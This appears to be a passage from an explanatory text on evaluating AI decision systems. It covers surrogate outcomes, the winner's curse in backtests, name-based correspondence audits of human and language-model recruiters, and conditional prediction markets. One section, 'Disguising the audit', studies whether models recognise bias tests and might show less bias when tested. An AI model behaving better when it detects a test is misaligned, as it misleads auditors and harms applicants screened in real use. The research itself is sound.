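Online companies call this problem "metric gaming". *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, gives the example of a company that finds a link between people's activity after 7 days and after 60. The company then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but people are no more interested in the product, so the earlier link between the two no longer holds.

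Using several early measures can help. Athey and colleagues describe a misleading advertisement that gets many clicks but no sales, and suggest also measuring how long people stay on the website. An employer could combine 30-day retention with early output, attendance and whether the recruit has asked about longer-term training. The AI has to find people who do well on all of them. However, if the employer trains the AI on the combined index, the AI may find people who score well on the index but leave anyway.

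### Gains that exist only in the forecast

A backtest, which estimates what the algorithm would have achieved with past cases, is even quicker because it needs no new trial. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019), which developed GeoMatch, reported that the algorithm would have raised employment among a sample of asylum seekers in Switzerland from 15% to 26%, an increase of 73%. The increase in the later trial was about 10%.

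The two figures are not directly comparable. In the trial, the agency fixed how many people of each nationality went to each canton, and the algorithm had no information about education or work experience. The algorithm could also assign people to only half of the places, because the comparison group needed the rest. With fewer constraints, it might have done better.

But backtests can also exaggerate an algorithm's benefit. Suppose a refugee has the same 20% chance of finding work in each of the 26 cantons, and a model's estimates of that chance are typically about 5 percentage points too high or too low. An algorithm that picks the canton with the highest estimate will usually pick one whose estimate is much too high, about 30% on average. If researchers then use the same estimates to judge the algorithm, they will report that it raises employment from 20% to 30%, although the true gain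 is zero.

This effect is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated refugee placement in a world where no algorithm could do better than chance. Evaluations that relied on a model's predictions still showed gains of around 60%. Using one model to choose the placements and another, trained on different data, to evaluate them did not reliably solve the problem, because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

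The safer approach is to count only real outcomes, from past cases in which chance sent someone where the algorithm would have sent her. This is the same idea as testing version 5 on the 180 lottery recruits. According to Bastani and colleagues, GeoMatch's developers, after receiving their criticism, produced estimates that do not depend on a model's predictions.

### How often do early results point the wrong way?

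Experience from online platforms is fairly encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and that the simplest early measure, the short-term version of the outcome one cares about, is often hard to improve on.

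This is a modest test, because a decision can be right even if the estimate behind it is wrong. It also covers two months of watching television rather than years of employment. The experts also knew of exceptions. When Facebook turned off some of its filters against low-quality content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people fewer notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

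Job training can have the same pattern as the notifications, because people on a course have less time to earn. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tested the method on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people that researchers had evaluated with a lottery. The standard surrogate index substantially underestimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment in the fourth year. In ordinary records, low early earnings often reflect lower ability, which also lowers later earnings. The index applied this pattern to the trainees, whose early earnings were low because they were in class.

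Early results would also have been misleading in the Swiss trial. Employment hardly differed between the groups in the first year, so an index based only on first-year employment would probably have predicted little or no benefit. An agency would need some other early sign of progress, such as language skills. Bansak and colleagues list early measures among the priorities for future trials because they would let the algorithm learn faster.

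Early measurements can also miss effects of a treatment that continues afterwards. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that in many experiments people remain exposed to the treatment, which can keep affecting them. For example, an AI's role ends by the recruits' first day if it only selects them, but if it also sets their shifts, its scheduling could lead them to quit in month eight, which a measurement at 30 days would not include.

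Each organisation therefore has to find out whether an early measure is good enough for its own kind of decision. The experts in the workshop agreed that this requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very useful for checking an index. They warned that the experiments a company has kept running may be unrepresentative, because teams usually stop a trial early when the effect is very good or very bad.

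An employer that replaces its AI every six months could use 30-day results to decide whether to adopt each version, while following the recruits from version 1 for the full two years. If it predicted a 6-point gain from version 1 and the true gain is 3, it should also doubt its predictions for later versions, especially if it trained them all to maximise 30-day retention.

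## What can fictitious job applications reveal about AI screening?

Without waiting to see how recruits perform, an employer can test whether a screening system treats similar applicants alike. A correspondence audit does this with fictitious applications that differ only in, for example, the applicant's name.

Such an audit is quick because it tests only whether an applicant would have got a different answer under another name. Unlike a hiring lottery, it can't show whether a rejection was a mistake, because a fictitious applicant never does the job.

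### What human recruiters did

Researchers used to send pairs of actors to job interviews, but two people are never identical, and the actors knew what the study was about. Written applications avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. They usually sent each employer two stronger CVs and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one CV a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington.

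Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 CVs to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Among CVs with white-sounding names, stronger ones got nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones, but the difference was smaller among CVs with Black-sounding names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to four pairs per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points.

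Detecting a gap that small takes about 6,500 applications per group, according to the formula for statistical power given earlier. The researchers aimed to send each company 1,000 applications in total, enough to reliably detect only gaps of at least 7 or 8 points at a single company. By analysing all the companies together, they still identified 23 that were very likely discriminating against Black applicants. The most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

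Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If all 108 companies had used one model that slightly favoured one sex, these gaps would not have cancelled out.

### The same test on fourteen language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models as recruiters. For each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Fourteen models each read one application at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

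Researchers can give a language model the same application under two names in separate requests, so that it has no memory of the first when it processes the second. Comparing the two responses comes unusually close to observing a counterfactual. In tests of human recruiters, researchers have to vary the details because a recruiter would notice receiving the same CV twice.

If a model accepts both applicants in a pair, or rejects both, the pair adds nothing to the gap. Only discordant pairs, in which the two get different answers, carry information about it. Write *b* for the number of pairs in which only the white-coded name got a "yes", *c* for the number in which only the Black-coded name did, and *n* for the number of pairs. The callback gap is

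(*b* − *c*)/*n*.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured the applicant with the white-coded name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the other applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. It gave both applicants the same answer in the remaining 22,628 pairs.

If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. Of 1,396 tosses, about 698 would favour each side, and chance would typically move that number by about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 too high, so luck can't plausibly explain it. (This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used. They also allowed for similarities among the four pairs for each job, which hardly changed the results.)

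The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours white-coded names.

| Model and release date | Share of applicants accepted | Only the white-coded name accepted | Only the Black-coded name accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
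| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, two favoured them by a margin that might be chance, and four showed no clear gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

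Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations, and suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have caused it. That is plausible, but they did not test it. GPT-3.5-turbo is also the only model in the older generation, so the results support the claim that recent models differ from it more strongly than the claim that all models of 2023 shared its bias.

They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' main estimate for human employers was 2.1 points, almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. But equal gaps can mean different things when acceptance rates differ, and the human employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nine in ten. An employer who wanted a short list would have had to use the model differently, which might have made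 the gap larger or smaller.

Names can affect many answers even when the gap between groups is small. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but these differences favoured each group about equally often. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 547 pairs, but its bias is much clearer because nearly two thirds of them favoured the same group. In the notation used earlier, GPT-oss-120b has a large scattered error *e* and little or no systematic bias *b* between the groups. An applicant could still lose an interview because of her particular name, although some of these differences may just reflect variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same question again.

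### Why earlier audits disagreed

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight studies from 2023 to 2025 that audited earlier models. Two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. The models are now out of date, but the disagreement is still instructive because even studies of the same model, GPT-3.5, disagreed. In one study, models preferred candidates with female names when choosing among several people, but suggested lower salaries for women when judging one person at a time.

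Lukk suspected that researchers' findings depended on how they asked models to judge people. To test this, he gave fourteen models 600 fictitious appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that suggested different races and genders. The models rated some appeals one at a time, ranked others side by side, and divided $10,000 among several people.

The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals individually but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. An auditor who used only one format could have reported that format's result as the models' bias.

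Models gave more to someone whose employer had laid her off than to someone who had lost her job through drinking. Differences based on the reason for hardship were roughly ten times as large as those between races or genders. Lukk notes that people make similar judgements about who deserves help. But if a benefit depends only on need, a model that makes such judgements is applying the wrong rule, and an audit that changes only names would not detect the error. A welfare agency could test its own AI assistant with enquiries that differ only in why the person needs help.

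### How much depends on the test

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in each combination of the three fields and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would look significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. After the correction, none of the 36 comparisons was significant, and the reversal did not appear either.

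A finding of no difference means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to measure them. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but their estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were not clearly different from zero. The largest ranking penalty in Lukk's results was 0.067 of a place, so the original test could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

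They then collected 12,000 more ranked applications for the hiring test. This let them rule out a hiring penalty for Black-coded names of more than about 0.05 of a place in the ranking. They could not rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's in lending or triage. In the hiring ratings, applicants with Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. This was about half the advantage Lukk had found, and it was not statistically significant after the correction.

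The two studies also gave models different instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank applicants equally, and suggest that forcing a strict order may have caused part of the reversal Lukk found. When they gave their five models Lukk's original appeals, both effects had the same direction as in his study, but neither was clearly different from zero.

An applicant's position in the list seemed to matter at least as much as their name. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the data can't establish which effect was larger. An employer that always lists applications in the order they arrive may therefore favour whoever applied first. It can prevent this by shuffling the list, or by asking the model to rank the applicants several times in different orders.

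The researchers also almost reported a bias that did not exist. When they reworded the rating instructions, applicants with Black-coded names appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The gap arose because their flawed method of assigning names had put Black-coded names on weaker applications more often. Under the original wording, applications with Black-coded names averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white-coded names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. An auditor should therefore check that each group has equally good applications before interpreting any gap, especially when using only part of the data.

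### Disguising the audit

A model that sees the same CV four times under four names may detect that it is being tested for bias and show less bias than it would in real screening. Researchers can make the test less obvious by using four different applications and rotating the names among them. The table shows this rotation for four applications of differing quality.

| Request | Application A | Application B | Application C | Application D |
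|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

In each request, the four people differ in both name and qualifications, much like real applicants. Over all four requests, each group gets each application once, so any difference in the groups' average ranks comes from the names or from chance. Researchers also rotate the order of the list so that no group appears first more often than another.

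Lukk's study found a larger racial disparity when the tests were disguised. In transparent tests, where the appeals differed only in the names, models usually split the money equally, and the disparity was $36. In disguised tests, it was $121.

Vohra and Ravikiran's models gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in the names, but did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. This suggests that the models may rank applicants equally simply because their qualifications are identical, which is a simpler explanation than that they hide a preference when they detect a test. The ties therefore don't show whether the models have a racial preference.

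The researchers also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for, once with a list of possible purposes and once as an open question. The table gives the share of requests that the models called a test of fairness or bias.

| What the request contained | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One application under names of four races | 100% | 89% |
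| One application with four different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, with names of four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

Models clearly recognised the transparent tests. The results in the third row conflict, since 70% suggests that the disguise failed and 2% suggests that it worked. Models also chose the fairness option for 74% of the requests in the fourth row, which contained no racial contrast to notice, so offering that option seems to have prompted the answer. The open question is probably a better guide to whether the disguise worked, although models may have recognised some tests without saying so.

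When asked to answer in their own words, models almost never described a single application as a test of bias. The models in Gao and colleagues' study also read one application at a time, so it is less likely that they distorted the results by recognizing the test.

### From a bare model to an employer's system

Both Gao and colleagues, and Vohra and Ravikiran, tested models with short, fixed instructions. An employer's system may use the same model with a different prompt, convert CVs from various file formats, search for keywords first, and reject everyone below a certain score. Each of these steps can add or remove bias.

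The cut-off matters because a small difference in scores can have a large effect on who gets an interview, or almost none. Suppose a system scores applicants out of 100, invites those with 70 or more to interview, and takes one point off everyone with a certain kind of name. If 5% of those applicants would otherwise have scored exactly 70, that 5% lose their interviews. If hardly any would have scored 70, the same penalty changes almost nothing. An auditor who knows only the average difference in scores can't tell how many applicants lost interviews.

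Outsiders can test an employer's whole hiring process by sending fictitious applications for real jobs, as Kline and colleagues did. The callback gap then includes the effects of the software and of the people who read its output, but doesn't separate them. Kline and colleagues found that gaps were similar whichever outside company supplied an employer's hiring website, so screening software was unlikely to explain the differences between employers. They sent their applications before today's language models were available, so this finding may no longer hold.

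*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict an applicant's personality. The products' results changed considerably with details irrelevant to the job, such as the file format of the CV. Researchers who pasted the CV text directly into a model would miss this kind of fault.

Webster also describes a study by Kassir and colleagues, who had ties to the commercial hiring platform they studied. Among about 400,000 real candidates, Black candidates passed at 93% of the rate of white candidates, and women at 98% of the rate of men. A correspondence audit compares applications with equivalent qualifications, but real groups of applicants may differ in theirs. A ratio of 100% could therefore hide unequal treatment if the group that the system penalised had stronger applications.

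An employer is best placed to run a correspondence audit on its own system. It can put thousands of matched applications through its real prompts and cut-offs, then remove them before they reach a recruiter. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) proposes tests of this kind for the software that employers use to store and sort applications. The employer would have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model, but it would not have to wait each time to see how new recruits performed.

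### What a name conveys

A name can suggest a person's race or gender, and may also hint at their age, social class, religion or country of birth. A recruiter who rejects Lakisha and accepts Emily may be reacting to assumptions about their parents' education.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find the mother's education typical of each name, and found little relation between it and how many callbacks the name received. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each combination of race and sex and found no clear evidence that some got more replies than others. Both results suggest that human employers were responding mainly to race.

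That doesn't show how a language model interprets the same names, since it may have learned different associations from its training data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts to compare ways of indicating that someone belongs to a group. The cues had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, and the choice of cue could reverse the direction of the apparent bias.

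Lukk describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed positive attitudes when asked openly about African Americans, but made very negative associations when only a person's dialect indicated race. A model might therefore pass an audit based on names and still mark down an applicant for how she writes her cover letter. An auditor can reduce this risk by testing several cues to race and reporting the results for each separately.

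Removing names may not make a system neutral either. When Webster gave the fast version of Google's Gemini a CV from an underqualified applicant, the model scored it 8 to 24 points lower on average with a name than with the words "Name Redacted". Scores were lower for all six combinations of race and gender, so the model may have been reacting partly to the presence of a name. An employer that hides names should check how the system treats a CV without one.

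### Equal averages with unequal spread

A callback gap can appear even when employers think two groups are equally good on average and have no preference between them. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection to such audits in 1993. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains the objection and proposes a correction.

A CV shows only part of an applicant's quality. Write *x* for the part it shows and *c* for the standard an applicant has to meet. The hidden part averages zero in both groups, but varies more in one group than in the other. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the chance that an applicant meets the standard is

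Φ((*x* − *c*)/*σ*),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets. The bigger *σ* is, the more likely an applicant is to be much better or much worse than her CV suggests.

Suppose *σ* is 10 points in group A and 5 in group B, and the auditor sends CVs that are 10 points below the standard. The chance that an applicant's hidden qualities make up the difference is 16% in group A and 2% in group B, so employers will appear to discriminate against B. If the auditor instead sends CVs 10 points above the standard, the chances of meeting it are 84% and 98%. Employers will then appear to discriminate against A, even though their beliefs are the same in both audits.

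Neumark's correction requires CVs of different quality within each group. It assumes that a given qualification, such as an extra year of experience, adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. If callbacks rise more slowly with qualifications in one group, the formula implies that *σ* is larger there. Researchers can then estimate the ratio of the two groups' *σ* values and separate its effect from any direct penalty for belonging to a group.

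Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten earlier studies that had suitable data. Just over half of the estimates of discrimination in hiring fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed direction. The estimates for rented housing were robust. The corrected hiring results depend on the assumption about qualifications, so they weaken the evidence of discrimination but do not show that there was none.

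People can also disagree about whether a gap caused by unequal spread should count as a false alarm. Kline and colleagues hold that an employer whose reply depends on an applicant's perceived race has treated people unequally, whatever the reason. If employers deny an applicant an interview because they think her group varies less, her group is still the reason she lost it.

The objection matters for comparisons between AI models because some are much stricter than others. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same applications, but GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of them and GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13%. In principle, this difference could reverse a gap between two groups even if both models had learned the same things about them.

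This explanation doesn't seem to fit the results well. If it were the main cause, the strictest models should favour Black-coded names most and the most lenient should favour white-coded names. GPT-oss-120b was the strictest model but had almost no gap, while GLM-5.1 accepted 65% of applicants and had one of the largest gaps in favour of Black-coded names. A better test would submit weak, average and strong versions of each application to every model. This costs little with a language model and would show whether the gap changes direction as the applications improve.

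### Fair treatment by a system that chooses badly

A system that accepted applicants at random would pass any correspondence audit that used enough applications. Webster calls the general problem the "Illusion of Neutrality", where a tool appears fair because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones.

He tested eight consumer chatbots in mid-2025, some in both fast and slow versions. He first gave each one matched CVs under different names, then checked whether it could recognise a CV meant for a different job. The fast version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, appeared fair on two of the three CVs, giving each the same average score under every kind of name. But it also barely distinguished between three applicants for a human-resources job, giving 92 to an HR manager, 92 to a manager from a bank's call centre and 89 to a finance specialist. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24.

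These versions are now old and Webster used only three CVs, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the method is still useful. An employer can include a few obviously unsuitable applications in every audit, such as a CV from a restaurant worker who mentions overhearing conversations about working capital. If a system rates that person highly for a post as finance director, the employer has no reason to trust it just because it treats names equally.

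Passing such a check shows only minimal competence. A system can correctly reject a waiter who applies for a finance director job and still be poor at choosing between two accountants.

The same limit applies when researchers test traits that might be relevant to the job. An auditor could submit matched CVs with and without a two-year employment gap and find that a system accepts 40% of those without the gap and 25% of those with it. This would show that the system penalises the gap, and it would take far less time than following recruits. But a career gap, unlike a name, might be related to how well people perform, and the audit can't test this because fictitious applicants never do the job. To find out whether the penalty is a mistake, the employer would have to hire some real people with career gaps by lottery and see how they perform.

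## Do conditional prediction markets measure what a policy causes?

A ministry whose AI system recommends a higher minimum wage can try it in only one country, so it has to rely on forecasts. Conditional prediction markets provide two forecasts of employment, one with the increase and one without it, from traders who lose money if they are wrong.

The difference between the two forecasts does not always equal the policy's effect. Supporters and critics of these markets agree on this, but disagree about how often the mismatch matters and whether a better design can prevent it.

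### One policy, two markets

Suppose the ministry opens two markets on what the employment rate will be in three years. A contract in either market pays $1 for each percentage point, so it pays $75 if 75% of adults have a job. Contracts in the first market are void unless the minimum wage rises, and those in the second are void unless it stays the same.

A trader buys a contract in the first market for $74.20. If the government raises the wage and employment turns out to be 75%, she makes 80 cents. If the government leaves the wage alone, she gets her $74.20 back, whatever happens to employment. She therefore needs to consider only cases where the government raises the wage, and should pay up to the employment rate she expects in those cases. If the price is $74.20 in the first market and $74.80 in the second, the ministry might conclude that raising the wage would lower employment by 0.6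 percentage points.

The economist Robin Hanson described how such prices could guide decisions in 1999, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, and later proposed using them to govern. He calls this system futarchy. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter article about experiments on the prediction-market website Manifold, summarises it in three steps:

1. Citizens decide democratically what they want and how to measure it, for example with a formula for national welfare.
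2. Anyone can bet on how that measure would turn out under each proposed policy.
3. The government adopts the policy with the best forecast.

Markets would settle questions of fact, leaving questions of value to elections. Markets are attractive because they combine information that many people hold separately. Anyone who knows something that the price doesn't yet reflect can profit by trading on it. Hanson has also suggested more modest uses. A legislature could pass laws as usual but drop a bill if traders forecast clearly lower welfare with it than without it. A company's board could use bets on the share price to decide whether to dismiss the chief executive.

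### Why the price gap is not the effect

Here *Y* is employment and *A* is the government's adoption of the policy. The price in the first market is an estimate of E[*Y* | *A*], average employment in the futures where the government adopts the policy. To make its decision, the ministry needs E[*Y* | do(*A*)], average employment if the government adopted the policy whatever the circumstances.

These two quantities differ when the decision is evidence about other things that affect the outcome. If governments mostly raise the minimum wage during booms, a rise is evidence of a boom, so traders will pay more in the first market even if they all think the rise destroys jobs. The ministry has the same problem as an employer that compares the applicants its AI accepted with those it rejected.

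*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, using an imaginary American election in which a society governed by futarchy makes the wrong choice. Dynomight gives a less serious example in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Investors would pay more for a bet that someone is charming and good-looking if the bet counted only when that person read Dynomight's blog, even though reading the blog doesn't make people charming or good-looking.

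Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias, and his essay *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a board that knows more than the traders do. For example, suppose the chief executive is equally likely to be excellent or poor. If the board keeps her, the shares will be worth $120 if she is excellent and $76 if she is poor, an average of $98. If it dismisses her, they will be worth $100 either way. The traders don't know which she is, so on their information dismissal is better by $2 on average. But they know that the board will keep her only if she is excellent, so they price the shares at $120 if she stays and $100 if she goes, which makes keeping her look $20 better.

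The board makes the right decision in both cases. The prices mislead only someone who lacks the board's information, such as a shareholder who wants to know whether to demand a dismissal. Hanson designed his version as a worst case. He uses diagrams with other assumptions to argue that the bias rarely changes which option looks better.

### Two coins

In one of Dynomight's thought experiments, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Each coin has a market in which contracts pay $1 for heads. When trading closes, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

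Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned this into a real market in which traders would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Coin A was more likely to land heads, but traders had good reason to pay more for coin B. If the announcement revealed that B always landed heads, its price would jump towards $1, the organisers would flip it, and its buyers would profit. If it always landed tails, its price would collapse and its buyers would get their money back. Someone who paid 90 cents therefore had a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no chance of a loss. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B's price up to about 90%.

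The final decision was still a good one. Dynomight accepts that the prices were right by the time the market closed. Choosing after the announcement gives heads 59% + 41% × 60% ≈ 84% of the time, compared with 60% for picking coin A at the start.

Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which nobody knows when the market will close. Each day, the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If they draw a 1, the market closes at once. If they draw a 2, they reveal the truth about coin B. Any other number changes nothing, so the market is as likely to close before the announcement as after it. If traders expect B to have the higher price unless it turns out to be the tails coin, their bets on B will count in 79.5% of cases and win in 59%. A fair price is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes before the announcement, the organisers will wrongly flip B. This lowers the chance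 of heads by only one percentage point here, but if coin A had a 70% chance of heads, B's price would still be higher and the loss would be 11 points.

Hanson agrees that both versions produce badly biased prices. He replies that they share a sequence that organisers can avoid, in which traders set the price, new information then arrives, and only afterwards does someone make the decision. His remedies all try to leave no gap for new information:

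- People who know what the decision-maker knows should be allowed to trade.
- The organisers should announce the moment of decision shortly beforehand, and use prices from a short period just before it.
- They should pay more for information just before that period, so that nobody holds it back.
- If the right moment is uncertain, they should hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait and decide later" as one of the options.

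The last remedy works well for the coins, because waiting for the announcement is the best choice and traders could price it accordingly. It is harder to apply to a minimum wage, because ministers learn about the economy continually and may decide for reasons they would rather not reveal to traders.

### When the market makes the decision

The most direct remedy is for the government to promise to follow the prices. It then can't act on private information, so its decision doesn't reveal any. But traders may not know what other traders know, and the final price will reveal some of that.

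Suppose a trader thinks a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads. She can buy a contract that pays $1 if it does, but the organisers will flip the coin only if the contract's final price is above 50 cents. She may reasonably pay 45 cents, because the price will probably pass 50 cents only if other people have found evidence that heads is more likely than she thought. If the coin isn't flipped, she gets a refund.

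Defenders of futarchy answer that this reasoning applies only to bids that don't affect the decision. The trader who pushes the price from 49 cents to 51 can't assume that someone else has found the evidence. If she pushes it past 50 by accident with five minutes left, she should sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely options may be too high, but the option with the highest price is still the best.

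That is a good reason to expect the bias to shrink as the decision approaches, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of success and trades at 70 cents. Option B trades at 50 cents, and one trader knows that its true chance is 65%. If she corrects the price to 65 cents, the government will still choose A and the market will refund her bets, so she earns nothing. If she pushes the price to 71 cents, the government will choose B. She overpays for the last few contracts, but if she buys equal numbers at each price on the way up, she pays about 60.5 cents on average for contracts worth 65. She therefore profits from causing the government to make the worse choice, provided nobody corrects the price before the decision.

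*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) explains that if a rule always selects the option with the best forecast, no method of scoring the forecasts can guarantee that traders will report their beliefs honestly.

### The Bronze Bull

Critics also use an example called the Bronze Bull to argue that futarchy would make this bias common. Someone proposes a statue of a bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. It would cost half a billion dollars and bring in less than that, so everyone agrees it would do slight harm. But traders also believe that a country builds such things only when it's doing well, so they will pay more for contracts that count only if the country builds the bull.

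Let *D* be the difference in welfare between good times and bad, and *τ* the true effect of the policy. Write *G* for good times, *A* for adoption and *R* for rejection. If the policy has the same effect in good and bad times, the gap between the two prices is

*D* × [Pr(*G* | *A*) − Pr(*G* | *R*)] + *τ*.

The first term is what the decision reveals about the times, and the second is what the ministry wants to know. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely and differ by 0.5 in welfare. The bull costs 0.1, and the government builds it in 80% of good times and 20% of bad. Among the futures with a bull, 80% are then good, and among those without one, 20% are. The price gap is

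0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.1 = +0.2.

Traders who know that the bull does harm would thus set prices that make it look beneficial. A useful policy can also look harmful. If a rescue package adds 0.1 to welfare but governments adopt it in 20% of good times and 80% of bad times, the price gap is −0.2, because adoption suggests that a crisis is coming.

The example assumes that adoption follows the economy, and the critics say that traders can cause this themselves. If traders all believe that governments build bulls in good times, anyone with good news about the economy will buy contracts on the bull. This raises the contracts' price and makes adoption more likely in good times, so the belief comes true. If traders believed that only desperate governments built bulls, the same process would work in reverse.

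Hanson's remedies would weaken this effect by giving traders time to trade on their news before the decision. Once traders are 95% sure of good times, the same formula gives a price gap of about −0.02, which at least has the right sign. But the bias is worst when nobody knows much about the economy and each trader has a small piece of the evidence, which is also when a market would be most useful.

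### Leaving part of the decision to chance

Governments can weaken the link between the decision and the times by making some decisions at random, but this does surprisingly little if all the bets still count. Suppose the government decides about the bull by coin flip in 5% of cases. The share of good times in which it builds the bull falls from 80% to 78.5%, and the share of bad times rises from 20% to 21.5%. The price gap is now

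0.5 × (0.785 − 0.215) − 0.1 = +0.185.

The gap would have the right sign only if the government decided more than two thirds of cases by coin flip, which would leave fewer than a third where it could use the market.

Chen and co-authors found a better solution, which Wang and Pfeiffer restate and adapt to ordinary trading. The government gives every option some chance of selection, however small, and the organisers divide each payoff by the chosen option's chance. If the government selects an option that had a 5% chance, the organisers multiply its payoffs by 20. The same inverse-probability weighting allowed 180 recruits to represent 9,000 refused applicants.

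In Wang and Pfeiffer's version, nobody gets a refund. A contract on success under a 5% option pays $20 if the government selects the option and it succeeds, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the option has a 40% chance of success values the contract at

0.05 × 0.40 × $20 = 40 cents.

The 0.05 and the $20 cancel out, leaving only her belief about the option. The same happens whatever the chance of selection, so traders don't need to know it in advance, as long as they trust that it isn't zero.

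The method also removes the bias in the Bronze Bull example. Suppose the government draws lots, with an 80% chance of building the bull in good times and a 20% chance in bad times. The organisers divide each payoff by the probability of the decision drawn, either 0.8 or 0.2. This gives good and bad times equal weight again, so the price gap becomes the true effect, −0.1. The government can favour the better-looking option as strongly as it likes, so long as it really draws lots and the odds match those used to adjust the payoffs.

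The proof assumes that traders care only about their average winnings from each trade, and have no other interest in what the government decides. In practice, someone who bets on a policy with a 5% chance of being chosen loses her whole stake at least 95% of the time, even if her forecast is right. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that giving policies such small chances also exposes the organisers to very large losses. And the government will sometimes have to adopt a policy that almost everyone expects to fail.

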